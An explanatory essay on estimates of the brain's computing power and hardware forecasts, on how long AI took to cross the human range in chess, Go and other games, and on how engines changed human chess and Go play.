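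The energy limit is based on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy for erasing a unit of information. A perfectly efficient conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper limit, because the brain doesn't have to work like a conventional computer, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is much lower.

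Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He describes the figures as rough calculations in a field without a consensus. It seems fair to conclude that Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures are both plausible, and that a band four orders of magnitude wide would show the uncertainty better than a thin line for either.

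### What a factor of ten is worth in years

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the point at which computers match it by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). The shift in years depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Delay for a factor of 10 | Delay for a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 5.0 years | 20 years |
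| 2 years | 6.6 years | 27 years |

The last column covers the gap between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, the ends of Carlsmith's main range. So even with yearly doubling, someone who accepts that range cannot narrow the date of the crossing to a single decade.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil claims that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his larger forecast by only about eight years, a million by 15 and a billion by 21. These delays are shorter than the 10, 20 and 30 years that yearly doubling would give, because he expected the doubling to keep getting faster. With doubling every two years, they would be about 20, 40 and 60 years. The length of the delay therefore depends on the future speed of hardware improvement, which was the hardest part of the forecast to know in advance.

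### The forecast for the 2020s against real hardware

Moravec's forecast can't be checked directly against a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), because he counted instructions. Some instructions add two numbers, but others fetch something from memory, compare two values or jump to another part of the program, which are not floating-point operations. A single instruction on a modern chip can also perform many floating-point operations at once. There is therefore no fixed conversion between the two units, and treating 10¹⁴ instructions per second as 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is only a rough convention.

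A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number has. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Chips can process many more 4-bit numbers each second. Neural networks often tolerate the lower precision, but a program that needs exact results may not.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, has a peak speed of about 56 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers and about 900 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The stricter 32-bit count is just over half of Moravec's 10¹⁴, while the looser 4-bit count is about nine times that figure. The price covers only the card, not the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly twice as much as in 2025.

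Kurzweil's recent figures support the same conclusion. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says that a dollar now buys half a trillion calculations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. On the radio programme Science Friday, he gave 135 billion per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He described both as a 75-quadrillion-fold improvement on 1939, but only the half trillion fits. He did not state the precision of the calculations in either case.

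Moravec's hardware forecast therefore came true roughly on time, and clearly did if low-precision arithmetic counts, which is remarkable for an extrapolation over nearly 30 years. Kurzweil's more demanding forecast of 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023 did not come true. Even the higher of his recent hardware figures is 20 times too low. His formula reaches that figure in 2019, so by 2024 the hardware was about five years behind his curve. On Science Friday he also put the human level at only about a trillion calculations a second, a ten-thousandth of the figure he used in 2005. By that standard, computers would have reached the human level long ago.

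Others had expected cheap hardware sooner. In 2007, a writer at the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, predicted that machines on Moravec's scale would cost $1,000 by about 2020. Two years later, he found graphics chips that could perform a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500, and said such a machine was within a hobbyist's reach. But he had set the required speed at about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, between Moravec's two later estimates, so a hobbyist would still have needed roughly $8,000 worth of those chips.

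A computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. The RTX 5080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that. The estimate is at least as uncertain as the one for speed, and Kurzweil's figure for the memory people use is about 80 times lower. Still, a graph of memory per dollar would have put the crossing later. Carlsmith notes that memory and the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of it often limit AI programs more than arithmetic does.

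### Whether skill follows computing power

The line at 10¹⁴ shows how much computing power a computer might need to imitate a brain. Unlike the human line on a test, it doesn't measure how well people perform. People execute instructions very slowly. Moravec rated human general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second, a level that mechanical calculators passed long before electronic computers existed. A computer that crosses the line may still lack the skill to do what a brain does.

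In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argues that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at around 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Researchers who had used $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and AI progressed slowly throughout this period. After 1990, their computing power began to double every year, and programs could soon read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess programs had access to much faster machines all along, and Moravec's chart shows that their ratings kept improving.

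This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power can hold AI back, but weaker evidence that plentiful computing power is enough, because hardware was not the only thing that changed in the 1990s. The speech recognition program Sphinx II, Moravec's own example of progress, ran on faster machines but also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Without those recordings, it would have performed much worse on the same hardware.

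His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed, arguing that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later made a related objection to Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought human-level software would require either a detailed understanding of the brain, which he considered unlikely by 2045, or a way to copy a brain or build an equivalent from scratch.

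Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to follow about a decade later as scientists learned how the brain works. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that although he argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, he never works out how many years that growth would take to produce the software.

Researchers got much of their software by training neural networks on large amounts of data, without first explaining the brain. This favours Moravec over McCarthy and Allen, since training turns computing power into abilities that nobody knows how to program by hand. But training itself requires computation, and the old graphs leave out its cost. They show only when $1,000 buys a machine that could *run* a humanlike program.

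Training a network can take far more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could classify 10,000 pictures a second but would need more than a day to train the network. Training a more capable system that required 10²⁵ operations would take the same computer about 3,000 years. The computer could still run a copy of the system trained elsewhere, if it fitted in memory. Moravec expected large factory computers to do the learning and then pass the finished programs to millions of robots, but his graph leaves out the computation needed for that learning.

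The lower lines on Kurzweil's chart provide another test of the link between computing power and skill. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, notes that $1,000 was supposed to buy the capability of an insect brain by 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to its hive. The military drones used in Ukraine in 2024 had comparable tasks but still relied on remote control. Piekniewski concludes from this that Kurzweil was at least two decades off, and that humanlike intelligence should not be expected before the late 2040s.

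The example does show that the date when hardware becomes powerful enough is a poor guide to when a machine will acquire a given skill. But it doesn't justify the new date for humanlike intelligence, which assumes that machines must match insects before they can match people. Machines have not matched animals' abilities in order of brain size. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with what Moravec considered a thirtieth of a human brain's computing power, at a time when no robot could forage like a bee. Moravec expected this unevenness. He compared human abilities to a landscape that rising water slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the highest peaks.

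## Machine and human ratings in chess, Go and other games

Board games let us compare people and programs directly, without estimating what the brain can do. Both follow the same rules from the same starting position and can play each other, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Chess also had a world champion and a rating system before programs could challenge strong players, so a record of human performance already existed. Games therefore provide the clearest recorded cases of the curves crossing, although the dates still take some interpretation.

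### What a rating measures

An *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number inferred from game results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points. If player A has the rating *A* and player B the rating *B*, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. A lead of 700 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.75)), or about 0.98, so the weaker player can expect fewer than two points from 100 games.

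The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives results for a January 2026 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which played 27,000 games against other programs. It scored 64.0% of the points, which is the expected score for a 100-point rating lead, but it won only a third of the games. It drew 62% and lost 5%.

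Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Whoever compiles a list therefore has to choose its level. Chess Engines Diary (2026) set the level of its list of Mac programs by giving Critter 1.6a a rating of 3050, which put Stockfish 17 at 3859. If Critter had been given 2550, the same games would have put Stockfish at 3359.

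### Two dates for chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level, a rating of about 800, to superhuman level. It counts from 1957, when a program played at about that beginner level, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list. The highest rating any person had reached by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

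The better-known date is 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ under tournament conditions. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won, it would have lost the match. Six games are weak evidence of which side is stronger, since a player who is 50 Elo points weaker can still expect to score 43% and will win a match of that length quite often.

Computers overtook people at chess in either 1997 or 2006, depending on the measure. Deep Blue, a purpose-built supercomputer, became the first machine to win a match against the world champion in 1997. The first program with a higher rating than any person was Rybka in 2006, which ran on an ordinary personal computer.

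The 2006 date has its own weakness, because the Swedish association tests programs by playing them against one another, as Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* explains. Those games show how far Rybka was ahead of other programs, but not how it would have done against Kasparov. Putting both on one scale requires enough games between people and programs to work out how the two sets of ratings correspond. If the Swedish ratings were more than 51 points too high relative to human ratings, Rybka had not yet passed Kasparov's best.

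Programs have gained roughly 50 points a year, so a mismatch of 100 points between the two lists moves the crossing by only about two years, and one of 200 points by about four. The choice of human champion also makes little difference. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882, set in 2014 and probably helped by what top players learn from programs, is still below Rybka's 2902.

The starting date is less certain, because AI Impacts found no transparent source for early computer ratings. The figure of 800 comes from a chart in a book by Moravec, who doesn't seem to say where he got it. Another unsourced chart, by Stephen Coles, shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which is odd because the first complete chess program seems to date from around 1957. Coles's date would make the crossing 56 years long instead of 49, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of half a century.

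### Four games and a test of vision

AI Impacts has made similar reconstructions for other tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | Evidence for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | A rating above any person's |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | A match win against the top-ranked player |
| English draughts | About 1956, before 1961 | 1994 | About 38, over 33 | Six draws with the world champion |
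| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | A win against a strong professional |
| Image labelling | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Fewer errors than one trained person |

Early Go programs had no ratings because they seldom entered human tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had to rely on informed guesses about them. The date when AI passed the best human players is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, and by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points. Even if the May version could have won only 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have been his equal.

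In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 and took the title when illness forced him to withdraw. It had matched the best player but not clearly surpassed him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns that its data come mostly from Wikipedia articles that contradict one another in places.

StarCraft, a computer game in which players command armies in real time, is a less clean comparison. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the program had not shown that it could beat the best player. The starting date also refers to the original game and the end date to its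 sequel. The result depends partly on whether the program may give commands faster than a human can.

The three years for image labelling cover a much narrower range of people. In this test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained level on five people, the researchers and some friends, whose median error rate was 19%. A program called AlexNet beat that in 2012, with 15.3%. The trained level comes from one annotator, who practised on a few hundred images and then got 5.1% wrong. A program beat that in 2015, with 4.5%. Hardly anyone labels images competitively, so nobody knows how well a champion would do.

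A fairer comparison would use only the middle of the chess range, from the average player to professional level, for which AI Impacts cites ratings of 1500 and 2200. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006, and at that pace they would have needed 16 years to cover the distance. Chess would still have taken longer, but about five times as long instead of sixteen times.

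### How wide the human range is

The crossing times are relevant to an argument about how long AI will stay near human level. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end, and the last two close together. He argued that people all have the same brain parts, so any two people differ far less in brain design than a person and a chimpanzee do. If AI progress followed that scale, a machine that took decades to reach the level of a dull person might pass Einstein almost immediately afterward.

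Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected on two grounds. First, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating increasingly good players. Second, similar brains don't imply a small engineering problem. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic can fix one in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone whose home-made car has just reached the same speed may still be two centuries from building a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could make people differ widely in intelligence, however hard it was to design the brain they share.

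AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that the best performers are often many times better than mediocre ones. A 1957 study by Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Such gaps may come from training or motivation instead of ability. AI Impacts also concedes that most of its examples of machines slowly crossing the human range are board games. In the quiz show Jeopardy!, machines went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in only two or three years, though that is just the top of the human range.

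Chess programs played like beginners as soon as they could play a whole game, then took about half a century to reach the top of the human range. Go programs took less than 19 years to reach beginner level and over 30 to cross the range, and draughts programs took roughly 4 and 38. If the human range were a narrow band, programs would instead spend a long time below it and then cross it quickly. Only image labelling fits that pattern, with more than 14 years below the untrained human level and three years from there to the trained level.

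This is good evidence against expecting a quick crossing in any particular skill. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim about general intelligence, which no board game measures. He has since said that he underestimated the distance, but that it took up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, which would be about five years.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander finds both sides persuasive. He first considers Grace's point about mutations, which explains why people differ. But he thinks it leaves open why the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. The crossing times can't test Grace's explanation, because it is compatible with a crossing of any length.

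Alexander then suggests that human brains may be badly suited to chess. A child with a powerful gaming computer that runs only Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be extremely slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way and playing about as badly as anyone can, in which case nearly the whole history of computer chess falls within the human range. On this view, computers should cross the human range slowly in artificial games and quickly in tasks that brains evolved to do, such as seeing. The five cases fit that quite well. His own counterexample is driving, which also relies on sight and movement. In 2017, his impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

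Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average is near human level. This fits the years after Deep Blue's victory, when people could still exploit weaknesses in chess programs, and teams of people and programs could beat either alone. Alexander admits that this explanation doesn't show why the average falls within the human range so often.

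His preferred explanation is that the human range is enormous. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that starts at 0 and gains 4 points a year reaches the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50, so it spends three-quarters of that time within the human range. This explanation fits the slow crossing in games, but it also implies a slow crossing in vision. The image-labelling result suggests a fast one, though it is weak evidence because it relies on one annotator.

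The explanation that human brains are unsuited to chess fits the table best. But there are only five cases, four of them games, and the number of years is a poor measure of difficulty. Chess programmers in the 1950s had far less computing power than the people who built image classifiers in 2012, so a year of progress in one period isn't equivalent to a year in the other.

### A straight line from exponential growth

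In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten compared chess ratings with computing power on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year, doubling every 18 months, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate. Yet the ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. AI Impacts' figures for the Swedish list rise at much the same pace, from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year.

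Programs gained 50 rating points a year, or about 75 each time computing power doubled, though part of that gain came from better algorithms. The steady rise in ratings depended on exponential improvement in both computing power and algorithms. If both had improved at half the rate, and their relationship to ratings had held, ratings would have risen by about 25 points a year, and a gap of 500 points would have taken 20 years to close instead of 10.

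Forecasters can't assume that skill will grow exponentially just because computing power does. Felten applied this to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. If designing machines is like playing chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. He found this very plausible but said nobody can know for sure.

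The straight line is partly a product of the Elo scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten discusses an alternative scale, ExpElo, which makes the same predictions from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. On that scale, a gain of 50 Elo points multiplies the rating by 1.33, so the same chess history becomes a curve that grows by a third every year. Felten prefers Elo because chess players already used it and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These reasons show that the scale is convenient, but not that each 200 points represents the same amount of skill. When a reader objected that game results can only put players in order, Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess.

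The crossing date is the same on either scale. The trend in past ratings gives a better forecast than the trend in computing power, unless a new method disrupts it. This happened in Go, where AlphaGo gained 363 rating points between May and October 2017. Chess programs would have taken about seven years to gain as much at their usual pace.

### Chess programs in 2026

Felten expected the line to flatten soon, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a suboptimal move 1% of the time and plays 50 moves a game. It then makes one mistake every two games on average, so at least half of its games contain none. If it draws those games against a perfect opponent and loses all the others, it still scores 25%, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 191 points. Research by Ken Regan put perfect play at about 3600. The best programs were rated 3400 to 3500, so Felten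 thought growth could continue for only a couple of years.

Programs now have ratings well above 3600. The table combines figures from Chess Engines Diary; Chessdom's *New record*, which covers the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC); and two pages of the testing group CCRL, namely CCRL (2026) and Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Chess960 and Chess324 are variants that shuffle the pieces in the starting position.

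| List | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| TCEC, after season 27 | Stockfish | 3707 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 |
| CCRL Chess324, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| Chess Engines Diary for Mac, February 2026 | Stockfish 17 | 3859 |
| CCRL Chess960, September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4093 |

None of these programs has surpassed perfect play, although Stockfish has ratings above 3600, Regan's estimate for perfect play. That estimate means little outside the scale for which he made it, since Stockfish 18's ratings on two lists from the same group differ by 264 points. Felten's timing looks too early, because the best rating on the Swedish list still rose by 29 points between 2019 and July 2020, and Stockfish gained 35 points on the TCEC list in the period up to its record of 3707. CCRL's rating of 3792 for Stockfish came eight years after Felten's figure of 3400 and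 is 392 points higher. That is close to the old pace, but the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026), co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, puts the limit for chess ratings at about 4000. He argues that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough program can always force a draw. Two weeks later, 16 programs were rated above 4000 on CCRL's Chess960 list. This doesn't refute him about ordinary chess, but it shows that a rating of 4000 means little unless the list is named. A guaranteed draw also doesn't set the highest possible rating, because a program could still get better at beating weaker players. AI Impacts makes this point about draughts, for which researchers found a way to guarantee a draw in 2007.

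Uncertainty about how the computer and human scales compare no longer affects who is ahead. If CCRL's blitz ratings matched human ones, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about half a point in 100 games against Stockfish. If CCRL's ratings were 200 points too high, he could expect fewer than two points.

Rating lists can't show how close programs are to perfect play. A correspondence chess master who commented on Felten's post proposed testing this with positions of seven or fewer pieces, because tables already give the perfect result for every such position. Programs would play the positions without the tables, and testers would count how often they choose a move that isn't optimal.

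## How human play has changed since 1890

Ratings show that chess programs are now far stronger than people, but are a poor guide to whether people have improved. Ratings depend only on how players compare with one another, so they would not change if all tournament players improved by the same amount. A rating of 2700 in 1985 may therefore represent a different level of play from a rating of 2700 today.

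Chess and Go players recorded their games long before computers existed, and researchers can now use programs to evaluate every move in those records. This lets them plot human performance over many decades, which is possible for few other mental skills.

### One yardstick for every era

A chess *engine* is a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, point out that engines can now assess play authoritatively and that millions of recorded games are available to analyze. *Move quality* is how close a player's moves come to those a much stronger engine would choose. To measure it, researchers have the engine choose a move in a position from a past game, then compare its evaluation of the position after that move with its evaluation after the player's move. This lets them assess players from 1890 and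 2014 by the same standard.

Engines express the difference in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. If the engine puts White 50 centipawns ahead after its first choice and 20 ahead after the move White played, White's *centipawn loss* is 30. The *optimal-move share* is the percentage of moves that match the engine's first choice.

Two players can have the same average loss but different shares of optimal moves. Suppose one player loses 0, 30, 0 and 210 centipawns on four moves, and another loses 60 on each. Both lose 60 on average, but the first played the optimal move half the time and the second never did. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) also counts errors by size. By its thresholds, the first player made one blunder (a loss of 200 or more) and the second made four inaccuracies (a loss of 50 to 100).

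Centipawns also overstate mistakes made when a game is already decided. A loss of 200 might cut a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 32% in a level position, but only from about 97% to 95% when the player is ten pawns ahead. *Accuracy* corrects for this because it is based on how much each move reduces the chance of winning. Each game is scored out of 100, and a player who always chose the move the engine rated best would score 100.

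No engine plays perfectly, so none of these measures shows how far people are from perfect play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) therefore treats the engine as a benchmark with its own limits. An imperfect engine is good enough for comparing eras if it is much stronger than all the players and does not favour the habits of one generation.

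### Chess: a rising line

The longest record comes from Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*. They analyzed more than 24,000 tournament games from 1890 to 2014, measuring over 1.6 million moves by 20 world champions and 4,274 of their opponents against Stockfish 8, a chess engine with an estimated rating above 3200.

Chess players' moves improved throughout the twentieth century. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) quotes the researchers' finding of "a steepening of the performance increase during the 1990s", when strong engines became available on home computers. According to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020), players born after the 1970s performed about 8% better than those born around the 1870s. Players improved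 quickly until their early twenties, peaked at about 35 and declined after 45. Over the 125 years studied, this pattern shifted towards younger ages, and the science news service Scimex reports that players under 20 improved the most.

Strittmatter and colleagues attribute the shift in the age pattern to *cohort effects*, which depend on when people were born, rather than *period effects*, which reach all ages at once. Because a player's birth year plus age always equals the calendar year, researchers need an extra assumption to separate the effects of all three. But the result makes sense if children who grew up with databases and engines learned more from them than adults did.

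LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a press release from Sunde's university in Munich, treats the results as evidence that people now have better cognitive skills than a century ago. The data can't support that, because later players inherited a century of published games and opening theory and could find better moves without being better at thinking in general. The release also mentions that players give up tournaments when they are no longer competitive. From about the age of 50, the curve therefore describes only those who were still good enough to keep playing. Sunde says the model can't predict whether the improvement will continue.

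Bilalić and colleagues cover a shorter period but follow top players more consistently. For every year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players overall, the 20 highest-rated under age 20 and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They compared more than 11.6 million moves, half of them by these players' opponents, with the choices of Stockfish 16. They left out games with fast time limits.

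The top 20 played at about the same level until the mid-1990s, improved until the early 2010s and then levelled off. A statistical test for sudden jumps found none in their accuracy. Juniors' accuracy did jump in about 1999, and nearly all the estimates of the date fall between 1998 and 2000. Bilalić and colleagues found the jump again when they fitted their model to the juniors' games with White and used it to predict their games with Black. This makes a statistical accident less likely but doesn't show what caused the jump, since the players and years were the same.

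The accuracy of the top 20 players correlated at 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available to players. This is weaker evidence of the engines' influence than it sounds, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The correlation was still 0.52 among players over 65, even though they hardly improved until the mid-2010s.

There are also signs that engines helped players below the top. A study by Gaessler and Piezunka, cited by Bilalić and colleagues, found that West German players improved more during the 1980s than Soviet players, who did not have the same access to chess computers. The computers helped only players who were weaker than the machines. The youngest age at which anyone had become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, was 15 years and 6 months from 1958 to 1991, and had fallen to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. This drop is also consistent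 with engines helping players, but titles are won against contemporaries, so they are less direct evidence of better play than the moves themselves.

### Where the chess studies disagree

The two studies disagree about how much players improved between 1995 and 2010. Bilalić and colleagues report a gain of around 2% for their top 20, and say Strittmatter and colleagues found a gain of over 8% in the share of optimal moves. If these are percentage points, a player with 30 counted moves in a game would match the engine on 0.6 more of them by the first estimate and 2.4 more by the second.

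Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the samples explain the difference, since the earlier study included only world champions and their opponents. Champions face different opponents as their careers progress, so the average can change even if no individual improves. The lower figure seems safer for elite chess as a whole.

The larger gain is also hard to reconcile with the World Economic Forum's account of the same study. If generations born a century apart differed by only about 8%, a rise of over 8% in 15 years would leave almost no improvement for the rest of the century, when play is supposed to have improved steadily. The two figures may use different units or adjust for different things. The evidence that play improved is much stronger than the evidence for how much.

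### No visible effect from neural networks

Chess engines changed in the late 2010s, when programs built on neural networks learned the game largely by playing against themselves. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose first ten games came out in December 2017. A free program of the same type, Leela Chess Zero, followed in 2018, and Stockfish adopted some of the technology in 2020.

The results in *Computers and chess masters* show that move quality fell among both the top players and the juniors in 2020 and 2021, which contradicts the introduction's claim that the best players improved markedly after this change. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits and online play during the pandemic may have caused the decline. The over-65s improved, but they started improving before the new engines arrived. There were also far more of their moves to analyse by then, so the apparent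 jump may only reflect better data.

Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and began to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages more often. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, a record for elite tournaments. Yet his measured move quality was slightly below its 2012–2013 peak.

The most likely reason for the lack of an effect is that chess players could already learn from engines far stronger than any person. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new methods added less than 30 rating points to those engines. Go players had no such engines until AlphaGo.

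### Go: a flat line that ended

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. They evaluated the moves with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, which simulated 10,000 continuations for every move.

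They scored each move as

100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's choice gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the score is 97.

The scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years, except that the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues speculate that players found better openings, failed to recognise their value and dropped them. Scores began to rise after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016 and strong Go programs became available the following year.

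The flat stretch may hide improvement from one generation to the next. Shin and colleagues adjusted for the identity of each player, so their yearly figures mainly show whether the same people played better or worse than in other years. If each new generation started out better than the last but then stayed at the same level throughout their careers, average play would improve while the adjusted line remained flat. This is a real possibility, since Strittmatter and colleagues found differences between generations in chess. The same adjustment makes the later rise more convincing, because it means that existing professionals improved and were not simply replaced by better ones.

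Bilalić and colleagues report that Choi and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in Go. The quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on neural networks appeared in 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

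The timing suggests that the programs caused the rise, and a natural experiment, which Bilalić and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Shin and colleagues, supports this. Professionals serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs, and they did not improve significantly while their peers did. But soldiers may also have less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, which could explain the difference. The group was also presumably small, so the lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that there was none.

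### Memorised moves or better judgement

A player who studies with an engine at home can memorise its moves and repeat them in a tournament. The player's moves would then improve even if the player had learned nothing about handling unfamiliar positions. Memorised moves count as much as any others in a graph of how well people play, but they make the graph weaker evidence that people have become better at thinking.

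The studies deal with this problem in different ways.

| Study | Moves left out | Memorised moves that may still count |
|---|---|---|
| Strittmatter and colleagues | Well-known openings and endings | New preparation that is not yet well known |
| Bilalić and colleagues | Moves 1 to 10 and after move 60 | Any preparation beyond move 10 |
| Shin and colleagues | Moves after move 60 | All opening moves, though they test for memorisation separately |

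Professional chess players often prepare well past move 10, so some of the gain that Bilalić and colleagues measured may come from memory. But memory can't easily explain why their estimate is lower than the earlier one by Strittmatter and colleagues, who removed known openings of any length, which should have lowered their estimate.

Shin and colleagues tested the idea most thoroughly. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's first choice, but the other moves also improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the data by move 21. Players' replies also improved when an opponent first strayed from KataGo's preferred sequence, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

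They also looked at *novel moves*, the first move in each game that departs from all earlier games. After AlphaGo, players made these moves earlier in the game. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, and dated them to just before the breakthrough. If players had merely copied new moves from programs, many of their moves should no longer have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

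Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09. Novel moves had improved more but were still slightly worse on average, contrary to the report in Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that they came to contribute more than known ones to the quality of play. Each game also has only one such move among as many as 60, so novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the overall rise, which is less than the title of the paper implies.

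The tests make it very unlikely that memorised sequences explain all of the improvement. But Go players also learn standard corner patterns, which they can use even when the position on the whole board is new. Players may also have memorised another program's moves that KataGo ranks second or third, and removing exact matches would not exclude these. Nobody has yet shown how much of the improvement comes from such patterns and how much from better judgement.

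Another difficulty is that players now learn from programs much like the one that scores them. If neural-network programs all rate certain openings above equally good alternatives, players who adopt those openings will score higher. Scoring the same games with several engines built in different ways would help show whether this matters.

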